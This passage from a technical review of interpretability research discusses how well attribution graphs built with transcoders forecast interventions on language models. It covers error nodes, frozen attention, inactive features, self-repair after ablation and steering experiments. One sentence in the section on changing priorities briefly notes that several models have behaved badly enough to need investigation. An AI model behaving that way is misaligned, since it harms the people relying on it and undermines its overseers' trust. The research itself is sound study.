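Differences in path length probably explain most of that gap. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the influence at each step avoids error nodes, the share that avoids them over 2.3 steps is 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60. At 78% per step, the share over 3.7 steps is about 0.40. These rough estimates are close to the published scores of 0.61 and 0.37. So a transcoder's replacement score can be much higher because its paths are shorter, whether or not the original model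 computes the output in fewer steps.

Zhuo and colleagues compared several types of CLT on the same 100 prompts. In the table, the JumpReLU version uses a threshold for each feature, and the other two keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

| How the CLT chooses active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
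| JumpReLU threshold | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU version has by far the largest errors, but it beats the version with equal layers on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

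These scores are for full graphs. In a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. On one acronym prompt, the default cut-off left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, so the pruned graph that people read can be less complete than the full graph.

### Matching outputs by a different mechanism

Error nodes record only the part of an MLP's output that a transcoder gets wrong. If the transcoder produces the right output through a different computation from the MLP's, the error nodes don't show the difference.

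The prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen may be an example. With per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and then "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features kept reinforcing each other in later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this chain, and it's unclear whether the chain exists in the original model. If it does, suppressing "Denmark" halfway through should weaken later "Copenhagen" activity, which should weaken "Denmark" further. A forecast from the CLT graph would leave out that feedback.

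Such cases are hard to settle in a language model because nobody knows its true mechanism, so Olah (2025) built a network with a known mechanism in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly.

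Olah then repeated one input so that it made up 5% of the training examples. It had a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned what Olah calls a datapoint feature, which responds to that input and produces all three 1s together. The features for the three individual positions shifted to be inactive on it. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. But the original network has no unit for that input and processes it like any other.

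An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a forecast. Suppose the datapoint feature's activation is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2. On the repeated input it is 3 − 2 = 1, and the transcoder correctly outputs 1, 1, 1. If the second input is lowered to 0.5, the original network outputs 1, 0.5, 1. The datapoint feature falls to 0.5 and, if the other features stay inactive, the transcoder outputs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. The forecast is wrong for the first and third outputs, even though the error on the original input was zero and both scores would have been perfect.

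Olah describes the note as very preliminary. Across the settings tested, datapoint features formed when the training data contained repetition and the penalty encouraged sparsity, and the strength of the effect depended on the product of the two. Transcoders for language models meet both conditions, since they are trained with a sparsity penalty on web text full of licences and other boilerplate. However, language models do memorise some passages, and for those a datapoint feature correctly describes the model. The transcoder alone doesn't show whether the model memorised a passage or only the transcoder did.

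Olah points out that a transcoder has to match the model's state after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

CLTs weaken this constraint, because an early feature can write directly to the outputs of much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a small network that computes a Boolean function by known steps. The CLT can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same outputs. For example, if A activates B and B activates C, the graph might show A activating both B and C, with no edge from B to C. The graph would then correctly predict that ablating A switches off C, but incorrectly predict that ablating B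 has no effect on C.

The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so a feature that writes equally strongly to two layers has a norm only 1.41 times that of a feature that writes to one. Using a separate feature in the later layer would add a second full penalty. The CLTs for Qwen3-8B fit this pattern. With the pooled rule, layer 3 had an average of 13.8 active features per token and layer 36 had 0.9, because features from earlier layers did much of the last layer's reconstruction. Few features are therefore available to represent steps that happen late, though this doesn't prove that the CLT skips any step of the original computation.

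### Larger dictionaries and matched derivatives

Adding features reduces the errors, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that unexplained variance falls by about 11% with each doubling of the dictionary and by about 9% with each doubling of the number of active features. These are relative reductions, so the first doubling would lower unexplained variance from 27% to about 24%. At those rates, halving it would take roughly 75 times as many features in the dictionary or 200 times as many active features. The latter would be over 70,000 active features per token, too many for anyone to read the resulting graph. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the fourfold ranges they tested.

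Better reconstruction may not improve forecasts. Ameisen and colleagues found that reconstruction and both graph scores improved with dictionary size. But when they perturbed features, they saw signs that the largest dictionaries matched the original model's response slightly less well than smaller ones did.

Olah's proposal is to train for the response directly, by adding a penalty on the difference between two Jacobians:

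‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

J_MLP contains the slopes of the MLP's outputs with respect to its inputs, and J_T contains the transcoder's. Their difference is the slope of e(x), which determines what a forecast misses when the intervention is small. In the sine example, this penalty would be large even though the error would add little to the usual loss. Comparing the full matrices would take a lot of compute, so Olah multiplies each by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average.

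In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the three positions were still slightly inaccurate. The penalty worked because the original network's slopes are distinctive. Each of the network's outputs depends only on its own input, whereas the datapoint feature makes each output depend on all three inputs.

Olah also describes how a transcoder can satisfy the penalty without copying the mechanism, by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to some sparsity penalties, but their steep slopes can make the Jacobians match. The tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use makes this solution less favorable.

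The Jacobians may not need to match perfectly. Olah expects that when a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian will have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of the sharing. Olah would leave the weak directions out of the transcoder. That makes sense if the aim is a simple explanation, but less clearly so if the aim is to predict interventions, because pushing along a weak direction still affects the original model. Even a perfect match on the training data would support predictions only for small interventions.

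### Neurons as nodes

An MLP's output is exactly a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so a graph with neurons as its nodes has no reconstruction error and needs no error nodes. Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because each one seems to respond to many unrelated concepts and neuron circuits seemed too large.

Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute the claim about size in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring neurons closed most of the remaining gap with SAE features.

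Arora and colleagues mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They chose the highest-scoring neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and evaluated the circuits on 40 other pairs. With about 200 neurons in the circuit, replacing the activations of all the other neurons with their averages left the model's preference for the correct verb almost intact, and replacing those of the 200 nearly eliminated it. They also reproduced the Dallas example in the instruction-tuned version of the model, where they found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

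These are interventions on the original model, so they are stronger evidence than a replacement or completeness score. But they test whether a set of neurons matters to a task, not whether an edge correctly predicts how much one neuron affects another. Also, the comparison was with SAEs, not transcoders or CLTs.

Forecasts from neuron graphs can still be wrong, because the scoring method freezes attention and normalisation and treats each neuron as linear. Llama's neurons use the SiLU function, which multiplies an input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. The method holds σ(z) at its value on the traced prompt. At z = 2 the output is 1.76. If an intervention lowers z to −2, the frozen version gives −1.76, while the true value is −0.24. Evaluating SiLU at the new input corrects this error, but computing the change in a transcoder's error requires running the original MLP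 again.

Ameisen and colleagues had also tested neurons, and found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better. However, they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero, because strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones. They chose the threshold so that the neurons would be about as interpretable as the features in their smallest dictionaries. This reintroduces an error made up of the weak activity they removed. They also used varied text, whereas Arora and colleagues used simple sentence templates. The two results are compatible if neurons carry a computation well but are hard to interpret.

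In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that neurons are more readable than the field had assumed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI...* (2026) reports that a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata worked on had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons.

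Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning. Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

Forecasts are calculated without labels, so a vague label doesn't affect a forecast on the traced prompt. A vague label matters when someone uses it to guess what a neuron will do on a new prompt. For example, the label "mostly detects pointed objects" is little help if the new prompt involves one of the exceptions. Different examples of the same task also tend to rely on different neurons, which makes it harder to apply a neuron circuit traced on one example to another.

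### Less emphasis on complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team has since put less weight on eliminating the dark matter. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that its priorities had changed substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

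Much of Lindsey's case rests on urgency. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and several have behaved badly enough that Anthropic needs to find out why. A partial explanation can be enough for such an investigation, unless the part that matters is in the error nodes, as it was for the scrambled malware request.

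## Fixed attention patterns and inactive features

Error nodes mark where an attribution graph is incomplete, but they don't cover what is missing because attention patterns are frozen and inactive features are left out. A graph can therefore have few errors and still omit the step that determined the answer.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head does two separate jobs. Its query and key matrices (the QK part) determine how much each position attends to each earlier one. Its output and value matrices (the OV part) determine what information the head copies from the positions it attends to. When position i attends to position j, the attention score is, up to a constant scale,

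s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

where x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. Softmax turns these scores into the attention weights A_ij, and the head then adds Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j to the residual stream at i.

If an intervention changes each vector x_j by Δx_j and each weight by ΔA_ij, the head's output changes by

Σ_j A_ij W_OV Δx_j + Σ_j ΔA_ij W_OV (x_j + Δx_j)

An attribution graph includes only the first sum, which is the effect of the head copying altered information while its attention pattern stays fixed. The second sum is the effect of the change in the attention pattern.

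The second sum can be the larger one. Suppose a head at the final position gives two earlier tokens scores of 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With full attention, the first token would add 4 to the answer's logit and the second would add nothing, so with these weights the head adds about 3.5. One feature on the first token supplies 1 of the 4 and the whole score of 2. Its edge to the logit is 0.88, so the predicted drop from ablating it is 0.88. In the original model, ablating it also lowers the score to 0, so the two tokens get equal weights and the head adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, a drop of 2.0. If the feature supplied the score but none of the 4, the graph would have no edge from it to the logit, but ablating it would still lower the logit by 1.5.

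A new prompt can change the edge without any intervention. If the prompt contains a third token with a score of 4, the attention weight on the first token and the edge both fall to 0.12, although the feature is as active as before.

Features can redirect attention in trained models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) found SAE features that represent whether a model recognises a person or thing. Steering these features made the model refuse questions about things it knew or invent facts about things it didn't. The features disrupted the attention of later heads that normally move facts about the person or thing to the final token.

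### Two prompts where attention decides the answer

Ameisen and colleagues report that frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts, and analyse two of them. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", which shows that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it attended to that token. From research on small models, we'd expect that it did so because "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time and the current word is again "Aunt".

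The second prompt asks when World War II ended and offers 1776 as option A, 1945 as option B and 1865 as option C. The model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from features on the "B" token and from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three "correct answer" features, and their interventions showed that these features were crucial.

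Predictions from this graph could be badly wrong if the answer options were reordered. If 1945 were option A, features for the letter B would presumably still be active on the "B" token, but the heads that had copied "B" to the end would now attend to option A, so the edge from "B" to the answer would nearly vanish. A researcher who assumed that an edge matters wherever its source is active would predict the wrong letter.

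Even in graphs that seem to explain the answer, some words may matter mainly through attention. In the prompt that leads to the acronym DAG, the group's full name starts with "National", which has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word mostly affects where the model attends.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the QK part. An attention score multiplies the vector at one position by the vector at another. If SAEs express both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

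s = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (v_mᵀ W_QK v_n) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_m is the activation of feature m at the query position (the one that attends), b_n is the activation of feature n at the key position (the one attended to), and v_m and v_n are the features' vectors. The software lists the largest terms. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so an unranked list would not be useful.

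Researchers also need to know which heads carried each edge. Between distant layers, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features after every layer, so each edge spans only one layer. They can then divide the attention part of an edge among that layer's heads.

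On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the name to the end of the prompt. These heads responded to names in general and more specifically to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only from the key side of those heads, so that the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. The original kind of attribution graph leaves out this effect entirely.

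On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Moving the "correct answer" features from option B to option A or C changed the model's answer.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to examine how the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Both sets take fairly similar features on "banana" as input, but the first turns them into a feature for plausible properties and the second into one for discordant statements. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Changing "yellow" to "red" on the query side flipped the answer from "Yes"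 to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. An edge from "banana" can therefore lead to opposite answers depending on a colour word that affects only the choice of heads.

QK attribution explains attention scores, but forecasting an intervention's effect requires the attention weights, which also depend on the scores of competing tokens. Raising a token's score by 2 increases its weight from 0.50 to 0.88 if its only competitor has an equal score, but barely changes it if the competitor is 10 points ahead. Kamath and colleagues can see the scores at every position, but they have to look for important competitors by hand. They also left out the effect of word order, which would matter if a passage mentioned several aunts. In the World War II question, error nodes still hid the inputs from other tokens that made the "correct answer" features active on 1945.

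Another drawback of replacing transcoders with SAEs is that edges through an MLP are no longer linear, and Kamath and colleagues warn that these edges may be highly specific to the prompt. The new graphs explain attention better but could generalise less well through the MLPs. The evidence so far consists of case studies with interventions chosen for each one. These are enough to show that the mechanisms are real, but they don't measure how often predictions from the graphs are wrong.

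Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use a different method to analyze the same attention scores in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components, and a head attends strongly when a query and a key align in one of them.

### Sparse attention and replacement attention layers

Another way to make attention easier to trace is to retrain the model so that it attends to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) added a gate, either open or shut, to every possible connection between two tokens. Further training minimised the number of open gates while keeping prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, with only slightly higher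 losses.

They then trained CLTs for the original and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer token-to-token connections and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Working out which heads carried each edge took minutes per graph rather than hours.

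These measure how simple the explanation is, and a simple explanation could still predict poorly because the gates depend on the queries and keys. An intervention or a new prompt can open a gate that was shut. The graphs also describe a retrained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the need for fine-tuning as the drawback of this approach. If the original model spreads a computation over forty heads, a five-head graph of the retrained model can't establish how the original will respond to an edit. The CLT-Forge library still freezes attention, though Draye and colleagues plan to adopt the sparse approach in it.

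He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, left the original model unchanged and trained a substitute called Lorsa to predict each attention layer's output, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa has about 32,000 small heads per layer instead of the original 32. Only 128 are active on a token, and each writes in a single direction. About a quarter of the attention units they identified were spread over several original heads, so studying one original head's attention scores at a time can be misleading.

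OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the graphs that Neuronpedia makes with these models for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs show attention units as nodes and list the pairs of features that contributed most to where each unit attended.

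But replacing attention also introduces reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues tried a transcoder-like replacement and found that errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they chose SAEs instead. Lorsa has a different design and may do better, but adding attention nodes doesn't necessarily make a graph more accurate.

### Features that the traced prompt keeps silent

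A graph shows only the features that were active on the traced prompt, but sometimes a feature's inactivity also affects the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default in a conversation, and features for familiar names suppress them. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph omits them for the same reason.

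Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. Such a feature is hard to find among tens of millions, because on the Jordan prompt a suppressed feature looks the same as an irrelevant one. So they compared pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. The "can't answer" features stood out because they were active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan.

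This works only if the researcher can guess the right contrast. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active. That search would require running many ablations of the kind the graph was meant to predict.

Suppression is easier to see when the researcher starts from the suppressor. *DifFRACT* reports that one feature in an image generator appears to suppress cat features when the prompt asks for a dog. Turning the dog into a cat required intervening on this suppressor as well as on the dog features.

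An inactive feature can also offset an ablation. Suppose we add a feature C, also with a threshold of 1, to the earlier example in which ablating A lowers the output by 3.2. C receives 3 from other sources and −4 from A, so its preactivation is −1 and it is inactive. Ablating A raises the preactivation to 3, which activates C. If C's weight to the output is 0.8, it adds 2.4, so the output falls by only 0.8. The graph has no node for C, so its path products still give a fall of 2.8. Rerunning the local replacement model, which contains C, would give the right result, but it wouldn't help with the backup route described earlier, because no feature represented that route.

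### Compensation after ablation

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and the best measurements of it come from attention heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a well-known circuit in GPT2-small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the name. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three heads and then held their best backup candidates at their pre-ablation outputs, the preference fell sharply.

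They also prove that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component using only its activation, its slope and the effect of ablating it alone. In GPT2-small, the best attribution score computed on the intact model ranked a backup head above another head 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their method, which measures how much more each head matters once the main three are removed, did so 94.1% of the time.

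Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most compensating units are already active and opposing the main signal in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on as backups. Removing the signal then removes the opposition, which looks like repair. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gradually weakened or reversed the signal from the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, instead of deleting those neurons. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough, whereas a unit that already opposes the signal should respond linearly.

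Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, but only for signals within the range the model normally produces. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the units for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. But they found the same pattern in the circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule and all seven were counterweights. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also supports their view. It reports that layers correct each other several times on nearly every token in ordinary runs with no ablation.

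The disagreement matters for attribution graphs because a dormant backup can't appear in them. A counterweight that is active on the traced prompt can appear with negative edges, and path products will then subtract its effect. Ahmad and colleagues worked mostly with neurons, though, which are rarely completely inactive. A transcoder has thresholds, so a gradual change in the neurons might still appear as an inactive feature turning on. Even if the backups in GPT2-small are counterweights, the ordinary attribution scores were poor at finding them.

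Compensation can also work through attention. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to steer 3% to 10% of all its heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts to. Freezing attention prevents this compensation, so an experiment that does so may show a larger effect than the same edit would have in normal use.

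The evidence is less clear for transcoder features. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) applied transcoders for Gemma-2-2B to a translation task. On some prompts, ablating essentially all of the most active features left the output unchanged, and the study found causal features for only seven words. It attributes this at least partly to information carried in the error term. The result would have been the same if other features had switched on to compensate.

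## How well graphs forecast interventions on the prompt they were traced from

Researchers test a graph by steering its features in the original model. That model doesn't contain features as separate parts, so they steer a feature by changing the MLP outputs by some multiple of the share that the transcoder attributes to it.

Intervening on a feature in a per-layer transcoder requires one change at one layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, so the researcher has to decide which layers to change and how far to let the rest of the model respond.

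### Constrained and iterative patching

The obvious way to intervene on a feature is to add or subtract its decoder vector at every layer it writes to as the model runs, but Ameisen and colleagues avoid this because it can count the same effect twice. Suppose a layer-1 feature accounts for 1 unit of a signal in layer 2's MLP output and 1 unit in layer 3's, and that the original model's layer 3 produces its unit by copying layer 2's. Subtracting the feature's vector at layer 2 removes the first unit, which leaves layer 3 nothing to copy, so the second unit disappears too. Subtracting the vector again at layer 3 leaves −1 there. The signal has then fallen by 3 units, although the feature accounted for only 2. The excess could become large over many layers.

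Their main method, constrained patching, works out the changed outputs in advance. For each layer ℓ in a chosen range, it fixes the MLP output at

y′_ℓ = y_ℓ + (M − 1) · a_s · (decoder vector of s for layer ℓ)

where y_ℓ is the output recorded in a normal run, a_s is the feature's activation in that run and M is the steering factor. A factor of 0 ablates the feature and a factor of −1 reverses it. The MLPs in the range can't react to the change, so in the example the signal falls by exactly 2 units. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs run normally again, but attention patterns stay as they were in the normal run.

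The result depends on where the range ends. If it ends at layer 3, the experiment imposes the whole fall of 2 units. If it ends at layer 2, the experiment removes only the first unit, and the second disappears only if layer 3 copies layer 2. The shorter range is the better test of the original model, but it leaves out anything the feature writes later that the model doesn't reproduce. A range covering every layer would fix all the MLP outputs, so the experiment couldn't show how the model responds. A feature's entire effect is therefore hard to measure with constrained patching.

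Iterative patching instead lets other features in the range respond. It recalculates their activations layer by layer from the changed residual stream, then puts the final state back into the model. This captures indirect effects within the range, but only as the transcoder computes them, and repeated encoding and decoding can cause cascading errors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits indirect effects.

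### Effects that are nearly guaranteed

Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting feature C, and C promoting token X. If a researcher suppresses A with attention frozen and B weakens, this is only weak evidence for the edge from A to B, as it would be for any direct connection tested this way.

The transcoder's encoder computes B's activation from the original model's residual stream, and the intervention subtracts A's decoder vectors from that same stream. With attention frozen, B's preactivation therefore changes by nearly the product of decoder and encoder vectors that determined the edge's weight. Ameisen and colleagues say that an experiment is guaranteed to confirm a direct effect if the patching range ends at the layer where B reads from the stream, and nearly certain to do so otherwise.

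Whether C weakens is a real test of the graph, because the original model has no unit B to pass the change along. C weakens as predicted only if the real MLP at B's layer, given the altered input, writes less of what the transcoder attributes to B. The same goes for the effect of C on token X. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues regard the knock-on effects as the nontrivial part of their experiments.

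Direct edges from features to the output can also partly guarantee a change in the model's answer. In the graph for the acronym DAG, the features for each word have such edges, which pass through attention heads but no further MLP features. Suppressing the "Digital" features should lower the score for DAG through these edges even if no later MLP responds as the graph implies.

### Choices that favour success

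Ameisen and colleagues call the validation in their case studies very coarse, partly because they steer whole supernodes and use the layer range that gives the largest effect.

Forecasts are more reliable for groups of features than for individual ones because errors for individual features can cancel. Suppose a graph predicts that each of six features raises a score by 1, and the true effects are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature's effect then has the predicted sign about 84% of the time. If the errors are also independent, the combined effect of all six has the predicted sign more than 99% of the time. A successful experiment on a supernode is therefore good evidence about the group but much weaker evidence about each member. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that features often activate on similar text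 and promote similar words, yet have different effects on behaviour. In one of its examples, a prompt asking for the colour of grass activates several features for "green".

The choice of layer range also makes failure less likely. For each supernode in the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer at which steering suppressed the answer most, so the forecast of suppression fails only if steering doesn't suppress the answer at any end layer they tried. They didn't select for effects on other supernodes, so the choice doesn't guarantee those effects in the same way.

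Some searching over end layers is reasonable, because constrained patching hides effects when the patched range is too long. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act on the answer mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond of an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of steering them to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended towards the last layer, because later features inside the range can't respond to the steering. A graph can thus predict which end layers should work, and naming the layer in advance would be a stricter test than choosing the best one afterwards.

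Researchers also have to choose steering factors, and Ameisen and colleagues call their own choice somewhat ad hoc. The feature they had to steer to −5 times its value is the only one in the "say _A" supernode, which promotes an A as the second letter of DAG. They attribute its weak effect at −1 partly to the supernode's size ("say D_" has six features) and partly to its indirect route to the output. When they add a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. If researchers raise the factor until an effect appears, the experiment can show that the effect has the right sign, but not that the graph predicted its size.

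Similar choices affected earlier circuit research. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments often vary and examines how these differences change a circuit's measured faithfulness. For instance, setting components to zero tests something different from setting them to their averages over similar prompts, because the averages preserve whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name.

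Strong steering can also damage an answer without providing much evidence about the features involved, so an experiment needs a control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines one for labelled groups of features. The control is a random set of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer as the group being tested. If the random set disrupts the answer just as much, the original result is weak evidence for the label. For single nodes, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares nodes ranked by influence with nodes ranked by activation and nodes drawn at random.

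These choices make it easy to get some effect in the right direction, but they less easily explain a more specific pattern, such as one pathway weakening while another stays intact. The most convincing results in the case studies are specific patterns like this.

### An acronym, a basketball player and a sum

The acronym study used the 18-layer research model. Its prompt names an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by "(N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These feed supernodes such as "say DA_" and "say DAG".

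Ameisen and colleagues reversed each supernode in turn. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for that word's first letter, as the direct edges nearly guarantee. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_". This result is more useful because much of the effect should pass through the features for single letters, so it at least partly tests the original MLPs.

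In the second study, the same model completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays and gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has two main routes. In one, features for "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, including football. In the other, features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities lead to basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football".

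Ablating either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer and a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. This is consistent with the two supernodes influencing the answer through parallel routes. The experiment could have revealed a strong connection between the supernodes in the original model that the transcoder missed. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the route from "Michael Jordan" also had a large effect on the answer.

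The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes features for other celebrities and some that respond to unrelated concepts, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. The experiment supports the claim that these features together play a causal role on this prompt, but it doesn't show that each one represents Jordan.

In the third study, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. In the final-digit pathway, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Meanwhile, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together the pathways produce 95.

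Suppressing the final-digit features on either number weakened the whole final-digit pathway and left most of the size pathway intact, including the feature for sums near 92. Suppressing the approximate-size features did the reverse. This is the strongest of the three studies because each experiment tested both a chain of downstream effects and a pathway that was expected to stay the same.

The answers themselves were harder to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "_6", the model confidently answered 98, and when they suppressed "_9", it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98 but not the 91. If the size pathway kept the answer in the nineties, 9 + 9 would give a final digit of 8, but 6 + 6 would make the other answer 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into explanations like this.

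Both answers fit a weaker forecast that damaging the final-digit pathway changes the last digit but not the rough size. The forecast of a particular digit was right once and wrong once. Testing only "_6" would have made the explanation about adding 9 to itself look like a precise and successful prediction.

Negatively steering the "_6 + _9" feature spread the answer probabilities over a range of about five numbers, and steering the final feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely. The researchers suggest that the wider spread may come from the features for sums near 92. They then studied these features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

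### Influence scores and ablations on 20 prompts

Case studies show that a graph can support good forecasts, but not how often it does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated every feature on a sample of 20 prompts and compared the effects with influence scores.

One comparison tested three predictors of how much ablating a feature changes the model's output. The change was measured by KL divergence, which grows as the new next-token probabilities move away from the original ones. The logarithm of this divergence was compared with the logarithm of each predictor over different layer ranges. Influence over all paths was the best predictor, followed by the direct edge from the feature to the output, and then the feature's activation.

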